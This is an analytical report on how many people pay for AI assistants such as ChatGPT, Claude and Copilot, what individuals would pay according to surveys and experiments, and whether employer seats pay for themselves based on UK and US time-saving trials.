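Anthropic's revenue limits how many personal Claude subscriptions there could be. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* says that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from enterprises. If the other 20% of the $16.3 billion all came from individuals, it would be about $540 million a month, enough for 27 million subscriptions at $20. The real number is probably far lower, because some subscribers pay $100 or $200. Claude also has fewer users to convert to paid plans than ChatGPT or Gemini. MediaPost cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

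Google's paid users are the hardest of the four to count, because employers get Gemini as part of Workspace rather than as a separate seat. In the March poll, 3% of American adults said they paid for a Gemini plan and another 3% said an employer or school did. The second group must include some people who have Gemini only because it comes with Gmail and Google Docs at work.

### Why people upgrade, and why most don't

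The most direct reason to upgrade is hitting a free plan's usage limit, which leaves the user to wait, accept a weaker model or pay. In March, Ipsos asked 1,032 AI users, some of whom already had paid plans, how often they hit a usage limit.

| Experience | Never | Once or twice a month | Weekly | Daily | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to wait before sending more messages | 52% | 20% | 8% | 6% | 13% |
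| Switched to a slower or less capable version | 57% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Prompted to upgrade to keep using the service | 48% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 12% |

About half of users had never had to wait or seen a prompt to upgrade. Only 14% had to wait at least once a week. This fits how lightly most people use AI. A third of users had used it on only one day in the past week, and 62% had asked for just one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day. Only 6% had relied on it heavily throughout a day, and a bigger allowance would be worth very little to most of the others.

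People who do reach a limit can often switch to another service. Adding up the shares for each service in the March poll gives 1.7 services per AI user in a single week. Someone who runs out of free messages on ChatGPT may already use Gemini and can finish the job there without paying either company.

A free assistant is an even stronger rival to paid plans when it comes with software that the employer already buys. Microsoft said its free Copilot Chat had "multiples more" users in January than the paid Copilot, which means at least 30 million. Microsoft hoped that trying the free version would persuade customers to buy the paid one. In January, an analyst quoted by Foley concluded that Office didn't help much in getting people to pay for AI. That conclusion may have been premature, because the number of paid seats doubled in the next six months, although Microsoft also improved the paid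 product and sold it in new bundles in that time.

People may increasingly pay for features that free plans don't have. In December, OpenAI extended Dots, an agent that keeps working on a task over days, to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers around the world, according to Faisal. Free users and Go subscribers are not on that list. Back in March, only 9% of AI users had ever used a system that completed tasks on its own, while 80% had used AI to look things up. An office worker has much more reason to spend $20 on an agent that chases unpaid invoices than on a few more searches.

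In the March data, people with paid plans use AI for work far more often than people on free plans, but it's unclear whether paying leads to more work use or the reverse. Epoch AI suggests that employers may be giving workers paid tools, or that workers may hit the limits of free plans and then buy a subscription or ask their employer for one. Both probably happen, but they affect a forecast differently. The number of paid seats will grow roughly in line with heavy use if heavy users ask for them, but it can grow much faster if employers buy first. In that case, many seats will go to people who would never have bought a plan themselves.

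In an Ipsos poll for Google, only 27% of workers said their organisation provided AI tools, so employers have room to buy more.

OpenAI has begun to show adverts on its free and Go plans, and some people will pay for a plan without them. But adverts also bring in money from people who would never subscribe, which makes it easier for OpenAI to keep a generous free plan. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2026. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, so that is about $1 per user per year. In the United States, Go costs $96 a year and Plus costs $240. Advertising revenue would have to grow enormously before OpenAI had any reason to prefer a free user to a subscriber.

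Anthropic's filing includes no plan to sell advertising, so a free Claude user brings in no revenue until he or his employer pays. Anthropic therefore has less reason to be generous with free usage, though it still needs a free plan good enough to attract people who might later subscribe.

### From subscriptions to white-collar workers

ChatGPT's 100 million subscriptions and Copilot's 30 million add up to 130 million. The number of white-collar workers with a paid plan is lower, because some subscribers aren't white-collar workers and some people have more than one plan.

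Students, pensioners and other people without jobs are probably the largest group to exclude from the count of subscribers. In the March poll, 70% of American AI users had a job. If the same is true of personal subscribers, 30% of their subscriptions fall outside the market. The share without jobs may be higher in countries where more ChatGPT users are students, but it may be lower among people who pay, since they need an income.

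Among employed Americans who paid for their own plan, 42% used AI mostly for private purposes. An analyst should include them when counting everything white-collar workers pay for AI subscriptions, but exclude them when counting only subscriptions used substantially for work.

Some workers have more than one plan. In March, 11% of people who used AI for work had used both employer-provided and personal AI, although some of the personal plans were surely free. Among people with a paid ChatGPT plan, 5% said they had more than one ChatGPT subscription.

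Some seats also go unused. Microsoft describes a customer as having "high usage" when more than 80% of its users are active in a month, so an employer could meet that standard with almost a fifth of its seats idle. If a fifth of the 30 million Copilot seats were idle, 6 million people would have a paid assistant that they didn't use, and their employers would be paying about $2.2 billion a year for those seats at the list price of $30 a month. Employers that check usage before renewing may well buy fewer seats.

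Polls are another hint that some workers don't use the AI tools their employers provide. In the March week, about 13% of all American workers used employer-provided AI (44% of the 29% who used AI substantially for work). In the Google poll, about twice as many, 27%, told Ipsos that their organisation provided AI tools. The real gap is probably smaller, because the two polls used different questions and the March one left out people who used AI mostly for private purposes.

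The table gives a rough estimate of how many subscriptions belong to white-collar workers worldwide. The estimate uses the guess of 15 million ChatGPT business seats and counts every business seat as white-collar. It also assumes that 70% of personal subscribers have jobs and that three quarters of those jobs are white-collar.

| | ChatGPT personal | ChatGPT business | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Total |
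|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subscriptions | 85 million | 15 million | 30 million | 130 million |
| Held by people with jobs | 60 million | 15 million | 30 million | 105 million |
| Held by white-collar workers | 45 million | 15 million | 30 million | 90 million |

If about a tenth of the 90 million subscriptions are second subscriptions, roughly 80 million people have at least one. That is 12% to 14% of the 560 to 670 million white-collar workers in the middle definition. Revenue is still the price multiplied by 90 million.

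The estimate depends most on what share of personal subscribers have white-collar jobs, which nobody has measured worldwide. If that share were half instead of three quarters, the estimate would fall from 80 million people to about 68 million, or 10% to 12% of white-collar workers. The estimate could also be too low, because the table leaves out Claude, Gemini and every Copilot seat sold since July. If those added 20 million people to the 80 million, the paid share would be 15% to 18%.

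## What individuals are willing to pay

Because most ordinary plans cost about $20, sales figures alone can't show how many people would buy at $10 or $40. Someone who buys a $20 plan values it at $20 or more, but the most they would pay could be $21 or $200. Someone who stays on the free version might value the paid one at $19 or at nothing.

Researchers estimate what people would pay for AI in four main ways. They ask people directly, have them choose between hypothetical plans, take bids under rules that reward honesty, or offer them money to go without AI. The typical figure is around $10 a month, but a few people give much larger amounts, so averages can be many times higher.

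### Asking for a price

The simplest method is to ask people the most they would pay. It is cheap and works for products that don't exist yet, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they name. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. It usually makes the stated amounts too high, but it can also make them too low, because respondents who suspect that a company will use the survey to set prices have a reason to answer low.

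Researchers can't measure the size of the bias from the answers alone, so they need real purchases to compare them with. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) describes such a test with students at a Swiss university. Some students gave hypothetical prices for a gym bag, while a control group made bids that could commit them to buying it.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues used direct questions to study AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from every area. Respondents said how much of the task they would want AI to do, how much they trusted it, and what they would pay for an automated version, both as a one-time payment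 and as a monthly subscription.

| Area | Median monthly price | Median one-time price | How much of the task AI should do (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace support | $8.99 | $15 | 1.96 |
| Communication | $5 | $6.50 | 2.37 |
| Learning | $5 | $10 | 2.26 |
| Household | $5 | $10 | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | $5 | $10 | 2.07 |
| Physical health | $5 | $10 | 1.95 |
| Creative work | $5 | $10 | 1.93 |
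| Travel | $3 | $5 | 2.40 |
| Mental health | $2 | $5 | 1.51 |

Workplace support had the highest median of the nine, although respondents wanted AI to do less of the task there than in travel, for which they would pay only $3. People may value help most where more money is at stake, even if they want to keep control of the work. The odd figure of $8.99 suggests that some respondents gave a familiar subscription price instead of working out what the help was worth to them.

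Across all areas, the median monthly price was $5, and 30.5% of answers were zero. Five percent of answers were $60 or more, and the highest was $5,000.

The sum of the nine medians, about $44 a month, may overstate what someone would pay for help with all the tasks together, because respondents considered each task separately and never had to keep to a total budget. Someone who would pay $5 for help with household jobs and $5 for help with learning might refuse to pay $10 for both. The sum is more than twice the price of a $20 plan that could help with most of these tasks.

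Many answers were zero and the rest varied widely, so Wheeler and colleagues first analysed what predicted whether someone would pay anything, then what predicted the amount among those who would. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of paying something every month by 52%. If 70% of people would pay, a one-point increase in trust would bring the share to about 78%. Among people willing to pay, however, trust had no statistically significant relationship with the amount. Expected savings predicted both whether people would pay and how much, and each extra point on that scale went with a monthly price about 15% higher.

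If these relationships are causal, a seller that earns more trust will gain customers but won't be able to charge each of them much more. To charge more, it would have to convince them that the agent saves money. The study can't establish causation, though, because people who already like AI may both trust it more and be more willing to pay for it.

The sample probably makes demand look stronger than it is among white-collar workers in general. More than half of the respondents used language models at least daily, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They also judged descriptions of agents that worked as intended, so they didn't experience mistakes that might have put them off.

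### Choosing between plans

In a choice experiment, respondents see several imaginary plans and pick one. The researcher varies the prices and features at random and uses many such choices to estimate how much respondents would pay for each feature. Choosing between priced plans is closer to ordinary shopping than naming a price is, but respondents still aren't spending money.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. Six times, each respondent chose one of two plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people could review the user's conversations, whether the company could train models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

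Zou's statistical model gives each plan a score that depends on its price and features, and a higher score makes respondents more likely to choose the plan. Dividing a feature's effect on the score by the effect of one dollar gives the feature's value:

> value of a feature = effect of the feature on the score ÷ effect of a $1 price cut on the score

Removing human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar in the monthly price made them about one point less likely. The ratio of these two effects puts the value of removing human review at $11.20 a month, so the average respondent would be undecided between a $10 plan with review and an otherwise identical $21.20 plan without it.

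People valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24, so a lawyer or personnel manager might pay more for it than someone who mainly asks for recipes.

ChatGPT Plus costs $12 a month more than Go, which has adverts. If avoiding sponsored answers is worth $6.46 to the average user, the absence of adverts accounts for only about half of that difference. Plus's larger allowance and additional features would have to be worth the rest.

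The values are probably higher than what people would actually pay. The plans differed in only four ways, three of them about how the company handles conversations and advertising, so respondents had little else to consider. In the same survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou also left the "neither" answers out of the calculation, so the results describe how people choose between plans once they have decided to take one. They can't be used to predict how many people would subscribe.

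*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes a simpler design that keeps the free option. The researchers recruited 306 Americans and let some of them choose between a free AI search service, a free version with regular adverts and better features, and a $20 subscription. The others could choose only the free service or the subscription. Comparing the groups can show whether the version with adverts draws people away from the subscription. But since the subscription always cost $20, it can't show how many people would buy at other prices.

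### Bidding with real money

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, named after the three researchers who published it in 1964, gives people a financial reason to answer honestly. It has four steps:

1. The participant states the highest price she would pay for the product.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than her bid, she buys the product at the drawn price.
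4. If the drawn price is higher than her bid, she can't buy it.

Her bid decides whether she buys, but it doesn't affect what she pays. Suppose a month of an AI assistant is worth $12 to her. If she bids $8 and the researcher draws a price of $10, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. If she bids $15 and the researcher draws $14, she pays $14 for something worth $12 to her. Bidding exactly $12 avoids both mistakes.

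*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants first saw the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

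The average bid fell by only six cents, less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expects a 90% chance of winning 50 cents should be willing to pay up to 45 cents, and someone who expects a 50% chance should be willing to pay up to 25, a difference of 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool, so even those who had seen it do well may have doubted that they could get the right result. If the same happens with assistants, making them more reliable may raise what people will pay by less than sellers hope. But an experiment with stakes of 50 cents is weak evidence about monthly subscriptions.

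*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a whole subscription, but the bids were hypothetical. In September 2025, 530 people in 52 countries chatted with four AI models side by side and then bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The average bid was $2.96 a week (about $12.80 a month), and the median was $2.50 (about $10.80 a month). About 18% of bids were zero.

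Participants' favourite model was a version trained on their own earlier ratings of AI answers. They bid 43 cents a week more for it than for the standard version, which is less than $2 a month. A seller would struggle to charge much extra for that kind of personalisation.

Nobody in the experiment received or paid for a subscription, so participants had no financial reason to bid honestly. The $10 limit also meant that bids could not show any higher values. Most of the models were versions of a small Llama model that was much weaker than the assistants on sale in late 2026, so the same people might bid more today.

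Even with real money, the method works only if participants understand it. Some treat it like an ordinary auction and bid low, hoping for a bargain. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites tests in which the method failed with inexperienced participants. Anthis and colleagues gave their participants a short tutorial, and none reported being confused.

### Paying people to go without AI

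Most users already have an assistant, often a free one, so researchers can measure their willingness to accept by offering them money to give it up.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers of 1,908 respondents in March 2026 let the researchers estimate what share of users would refuse any given amount.

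Half of users would give up AI for about $11.40 a month. The average was much higher, at $124.50, and depends heavily on the 12% of respondents who refused even $500. If they represent 12% of all users and each is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 to the average, nearly half of it. A limit above $500 would have raised the average further.

Frequent use had the strongest link with how much people valued AI. After adjusting for other differences, the median was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It was $9.10 higher for people who used AI for work and only $2.90 higher for those with a paid plan. The last difference may be small partly because people who give up a product also stop paying for it, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. A subscriber who pays $20 and would accept $30 to go without AI therefore values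 it at $50 before subtracting the cost of the plan.

The researchers multiplied the average by 115 million American users and 12 months to get $172 billion a year. This is their estimate of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth in that period came from new users.

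The offers in these surveys were hypothetical, but some software developers have turned down real pay rather than work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a paid study of how much AI speeds up programming, and a growing number of developers declined to take part for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off by itself. Still, refusing $50 an hour to avoid working without AI is stronger evidence that someone values it than a survey answer is. Developers are among the heaviest users of AI, though, and most office workers would probably be less reluctant to give it up.

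### What workers would give up for AI training

Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026) reports the results of a similar question about jobs that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked in November 2025. Workers whose employers offered no AI training said how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job with extensive training. Workers who already had access said how large a raise they would need to take an identical job without it.

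| | Workers without access to training | Workers with access to training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pay cut to gain it | Raise needed to lose it |
| Average | 11.4% of salary | 24.2% of salary |
| Median | 0% | 15% |
| Answered zero | 61% | 26% |
| Answered more than 10% | 19% | 53% |

One explanation for the gap is loss aversion, people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Another is that the two groups have different jobs. Employers are more likely to offer training where AI is useful, and workers who care about training may look for such employers. Budgets probably matter too. A worker with rent to pay can't give up a quarter of her salary to get training, but she can say she would need a 25% raise to go without it.

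The 11.4% average looks too high even as a measure of what training is worth. Only 19% of workers without access would give up more than a tenth of their pay, and another 20% would give up a smaller share. Even if everyone in the second group would give up the full 10%, the first group would have to give up about half their pay on average for the overall average to reach 11.4%. Some workers in the first group probably misread the question or answered carelessly. The median, which is zero, is a better guide to the typical worker.

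These answers also don't measure the value of a subscription. On a salary of $70,000, 11.4% is about $8,000 a year, or 33 times the $240 a worker would pay to buy a $20-a-month plan herself. She might accept a lower salary for training because she expects it to lead to promotion or protect her from losing her job. Workers without a college degree would give up more pay for training than graduates, although they are less than half as likely to use AI at work. Many of them seem to value the chance to learn a skill they don't yet use.

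### Typical users and average users

Three of the studies give a monthly value for AI itself.

| Study | What people valued | Highest possible answer per month | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | An agent for one workplace task | No limit | $8.99 | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | A subscription to one AI model | about $43 | about $10.80 | about $12.80 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Access to all AI tools | $500 | $11.40 | $124.50 |

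The medians are surprisingly close given how different the questions were, though some of the agreement must be luck. In each case, the typical person's valuation was only about half the price of a $20 plan, which is consistent with most users not paying.

The two averages differ nearly tenfold, and much of the difference comes from the limits on what people could answer. A person who valued AI at $500 a month could bid no more than about $43 in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Anyone who multiplies such an average by a number of workers should check how high the answers could go.

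### Why surplus is not revenue

The $172 billion surplus is far larger than what sellers earn from consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare it with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, although that figure is a forecast Gartner published in the middle of the year. Sellers could not collect the difference by raising their prices.

Slides by Collis, who co-wrote the Stanford study, give the share of users in an earlier survey who refused to give up AI for each amount offered. The last column shows what a seller would earn from 100 users if everyone who refused an amount would also pay that amount for AI.

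| Monthly offer | Share who would rather keep AI | Imaginary revenue from 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $56 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $326 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $842 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $1,562 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $4,125 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $4,880 |

Far fewer users have a $20 plan than the 42% we would expect if the survey answers showed what people would pay. On that reading, sellers should also charge $400 a month. A respondent can refuse $400 in a survey without giving up anything she already has, but paying $400 a month would mean giving up something else, such as a car.

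The question is also about losing every AI tool at once, but a seller can withdraw only its own. If OpenAI raises the price of Plus, its customers can still use free ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Suppose an accountant values AI at $60 a month and gets $45 of that value from free versions. A paid plan is then worth at most $15 more to her, so she won't buy it for $20. In the Stanford study, users of different assistants gave similar valuations, and using several products made no significant difference to the valuations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to swap.

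A free version can keep people from paying for AI even when they find it useful. For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025, when a typical plan cost $20. Most students (68.5%) believed AI improved their understanding of course material. Among those who used AI, 88.1% used the free version of ChatGPT and 12.7% used the paid one.

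Sellers of earlier technologies also captured little of the value they created. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 3% of the total benefits from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. AI companies could keep a larger or smaller share, but a large surplus alone is no reason to expect large revenue later.

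### Ten workers, one price

A seller charging a single price couldn't collect everything workers are willing to pay, even if it had no rivals and knew exactly what each person would pay. For example, if ten workers valued a plan at $0, $0, $0, $5, $9, $15, $20, $30, $60 and $200 a month, the total would be $339. The average would be $33.90, but the median would be only $12.

| Monthly price | Buyers | Revenue |
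|---|---|---|
| $5 | 7 | $35 |
| $9 | 6 | $54 |
| $15 | 5 | $75 |
| $20 | 4 | $80 |
| $30 | 3 | $90 |
| $60 | 2 | $120 |
| $200 | 1 | $200 |

At $20, four workers buy and the seller earns $80, less than a quarter of the plan's total value to all seven workers. The buyers value the plan at $310 in total, so they keep a surplus of $230. The three workers who value it at $5, $9 and $15 don't buy.

A price of $200 brings in more money, but all of it comes from one person. If he leaves for a rival that charges $150, revenue falls to zero. The seller also has to know he exists, and a survey of ten other workers might not include anyone like him.

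Offering two plans can bring in more revenue than either price alone. With a basic plan at $20 and a premium plan at $200, three workers pay $20 and the heaviest user pays $200, for a total of $260. This works only if the basic plan is worth no more than $20 to the heaviest user, as might be the case if he would use up its allowance in the first few days of the month.

If the basic plan were worth $50 to him, he could buy it for $20 and be $30 better off. To keep him on the premium plan, the seller would have to leave him at least $30 better off there too, so it could charge no more than $170, and total revenue would fall to $230. If the basic plan met all his needs, he would pay only $20, and revenue would return to $80. Usage limits are therefore a large part of what stops customers like him from switching to the basic plan. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic sell plans at $100 or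 more that mainly offer a larger allowance.

In this example, the basic plan would also earn $60 a month at a price of $15, $30 or $60, because it would have four, two or one subscribers. A seller that wants as many subscribers as possible would choose $15, while one that wants to save on computing would choose $60.

A free version reduces what workers would pay for the full plan. Suppose it gives every worker half of the full plan's value. Each would then pay at most half as much as before to upgrade, so only two of them would pay $20, and revenue from a single $20 plan would fall from $80 to $40. The workers value AI as much as before, and five of the eight who don't pay are now better off. The other three have no use for the plan even when it is free.

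### What happens when prices change

Real price changes would be the best test of these estimates, but their effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens at the same time. When Google cut its top plan from $250 to $200, it needed 25% more subscribers to earn the same revenue. Even if subscriber numbers rose by that much, better models could explain part of the increase.

OpenAI's Go plan is a larger test. Its US price of $8 a month is close to the medians in the surveys, so the plan should attract many people who would never pay $20 for Plus. But each Plus subscriber who switches to Go costs OpenAI $12 a month in revenue, so OpenAI needs three new Go subscribers to make up for every two who switch.

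If the share of weekly users who pay had stayed at its February level, ChatGPT would have had about 79 million paying subscribers in December instead of 100 million. The cheap Go plan may account for many of the extra 21 million. But OpenAI also added features to its paid plans and sold more business seats during those months, and it hasn't said how many Go subscribers used to have Plus.

Zou's experiment avoids these problems, though its estimate is only for imaginary plans. Suppose that two $20 plans each attract half of 100 customers and that one of them raises its price to $25. If its share fell by one percentage point for each extra dollar, it would keep about 45 customers, and its monthly revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,125. A real seller would probably gain less or even lose money, because some customers could cancel and go back to a free version, which the calculation doesn't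 allow.

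## What a seat is worth to an employer

The typical individual values AI at about $10 a month, but an employer may find a $30 seat cheap because it already pays for its workers' time and the seat costs very little next to a salary. Whether the seat is worth buying depends on how much time the assistant saves and what workers do with that time.

### The break-even calculation

An employer can estimate the monthly gain from a seat like this:

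> gain = hours saved × hourly cost of the worker × share of saved time put to use − monthly cost of the seat

An American on the average salary of about $70,000 costs an employer roughly $50 an hour, including benefits and payroll taxes.

At that rate, a $30 seat costs as much as 36 minutes of work. If the worker does something equally useful with every minute she saves, the seat pays for itself once she saves 36 minutes a month, or less than two minutes per working day. If only a fifth of the saved time goes to useful work, she has to save three hours a month, or about nine minutes per working day.

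Two hours of training add $100 of her time to the cost of the licence, or about $8 a month over the first year. If security reviews and technical support add another $2 a month, the seat costs $40 a month in total. The break-even point rises to 48 minutes, or four hours if only a fifth of the time saved is useful.

Checking the assistant's work reduces the time it saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write without an assistant and only 20 minutes with one, plus 15 to check. The worker saves 25 minutes, but she will estimate 40 if she forgets to count the checking.

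### How much time workers save

The highest estimates come from asking users. In OpenAI's survey in December 2025, enterprise users reported saving an average of 54 minutes a day, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz.

The best-known British estimate of the time an AI assistant saves is 43 minutes a day. It comes from a National Health Service trial in which more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. The estimate is much weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?* summarises a freedom-of-information story in the magazine Private Eye, which traced the estimate to 86 case studies. The participating organisations nominated the cases, and staff estimated their own savings.

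The same NHS document also gives savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month (only about 12 minutes per working day). Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot projects to the British government, wrote the document.

The government also said that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month. That is roughly 43 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people, the number in the trial. The same daily saving for the 505,000 staff in the later NHS contract would be about 7 million hours a month.

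Early reports from Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, describe smaller savings. According to Microsoft, over a third of users there save one to two hours a week in Teams, its meetings and chat program, and nearly 10% save three to four hours. Saving 43 minutes a day would be about 3.6 hours a week, but these users may also save time in other programs.

The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a trial in which 20,000 civil servants were given Copilot for three months in late 2024 and asked about the results. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* puts the share of participants who saved no time at 17%.

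Neither trial compared users with similar people who didn't have Copilot, but the Department for Work and Pensions did in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The 19-minute figure is hard to interpret. The savings on two of the eight tasks, searching for information and writing emails, were 26 and 25 minutes a day, so 19 minutes can't be the total for all eight unless people spent longer on some of the others. It may be an average per task. The department also gave out licences first come, first served, so users may have differed from non-users in ways that the adjustment missed.

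HMRC, the British tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random, which kept enthusiasts from taking them all. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants saved an estimated 2% to 3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes. The estimate is based on participants' own reports, which HMRC adjusted downwards to allow for uneven use and for biases in who answered the survey.

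*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial that used software records instead of workers' estimates. Half of the 7,137 workers in the trial were given an assistant built into their office software. Over six months, access to it cut the time people spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For those who used the assistant in more than half of the weeks, the reduction was 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour average matters more for an employer's budget, because the employer also pays for idle seats. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

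The next table applies the break-even calculation to the five daily estimates, assuming 21 working days a month and a worker who costs $50 an hour.

| Study | Basis of the estimate | Minutes saved per day | Monthly value if all of it is useful | Share that must be useful to cover a $30 seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Survey of enterprise users | 54 | $945 | 3% |
| NHS | 86 nominated case studies | 43 | $753 | 4% |
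| Government Digital Service | Survey of users, no comparison group | 26 | $455 | 7% |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey of users and non-users | 19 | $333 | 9% |
| HMRC | Self-reports after random allocation, adjusted | 12 | $210 | 14% |

The estimates fall as the methods get stricter, but even HMRC's estimate of 12 minutes saved would justify a $30 seat if workers spent a seventh of that time on useful work. The British trials ran in 2024 and early 2025, and today's assistants can do much more, so repeat trials might well show larger savings.

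### Why people overestimate their savings

A worker who reports how much time an assistant saved has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and that guess can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

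People may also leave out failed attempts. The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), corrected for this in a trial with 1,000 licences. Staff kept a diary of every task they used Copilot for and estimated how long each would have taken without it. If they threw the result away, or had only done the task because they had Copilot, the department counted the time they spent as a loss.

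Suppose a civil servant uses Copilot for two drafts. Each takes her ten minutes and would have taken 30 without AI. She uses one and discards the other. The first saves 20 minutes and the second wastes ten, so she saves an average of five minutes per draft. If she remembered only the draft she used, she would report a saving of 20 minutes per draft.

After these corrections, the department found that Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, with the largest savings on written work, but that scheduling and making images took longer. The department also watched a few people at work. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that they made slides about seven minutes faster with Copilot, but that the slides were worse and needed correcting.

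American workers report a similar mix. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI's report on its July poll with Ipsos, found that people saved time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though some of those workers may have been doing the task more often or more thoroughly. Workers used 66% of the AI output unchanged or with minor edits.

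People who answer a survey may also have gained more than those who ignore it. In the Work and Pensions trial, 48% of licence holders responded. If respondents saved an average of 30 minutes a day and the other licence holders saved 10, the survey average would be 30 minutes, but the true average would be about 20. The department also warns that some respondents tend to agree with positive statements whatever they think.

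Another error is to apply the saving on one task to the whole job. The UK government's *AI coding assistant trial* cites two studies of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. In one, developers finished a set task in 1 hour 11 minutes with AI and 2 hours 41 minutes without it. In the other, a field experiment, developers with Copilot completed between 7.5% and 21% more pull requests (program changes submitted for approval) a week. These results are compatible, because cutting 55% from the time for a task that fills a fifth of the week saves 11% of the week.

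### When saved time becomes money

An employer's budget improves only if the employer spends less or sells more. If an accountant finishes her work at four o'clock and then chats with colleagues, she costs as much as before.

Small time savings are especially hard to turn into cash. Forty workers who each save 12 minutes a day save a combined eight hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. The employer could leave one post empty when somebody retires if all 40 process the same kind of invoice. But if they work in 40 different teams, no job disappears and each worker has a slightly easier day.

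In focus groups for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, British family doctors said they used the time AI saved them mainly to rest and work less overtime, while policymakers had hoped for more appointments. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions said they moved on to work they considered more valuable, such as planning and project delivery. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement either, though the department interviewed only six of them.

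*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to administrative data on earnings and hours. Workers estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, close to HMRC's result. But the tools had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Employers could still have gained from better or additional work that didn't show up in pay. The surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, when few people had assistants that could complete long tasks alone.

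Employers save money more directly when AI replaces something they used to buy. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. A firm that stops paying a freelancer $500 a month for data analysis can pay for 16 seats with that money. When the task used to go to a salaried coworker, the firm again saves only if it finds that coworker other useful work.

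Employers may also value happier staff. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. If replacing a worker costs $10,000, a $360-a-year seat would pay for itself if it lowered the worker's chance of leaving that year by 3.6 percentage points. None of the trials measured resignations, so it is unknown whether a seat has this effect.

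### Could sellers charge much more?

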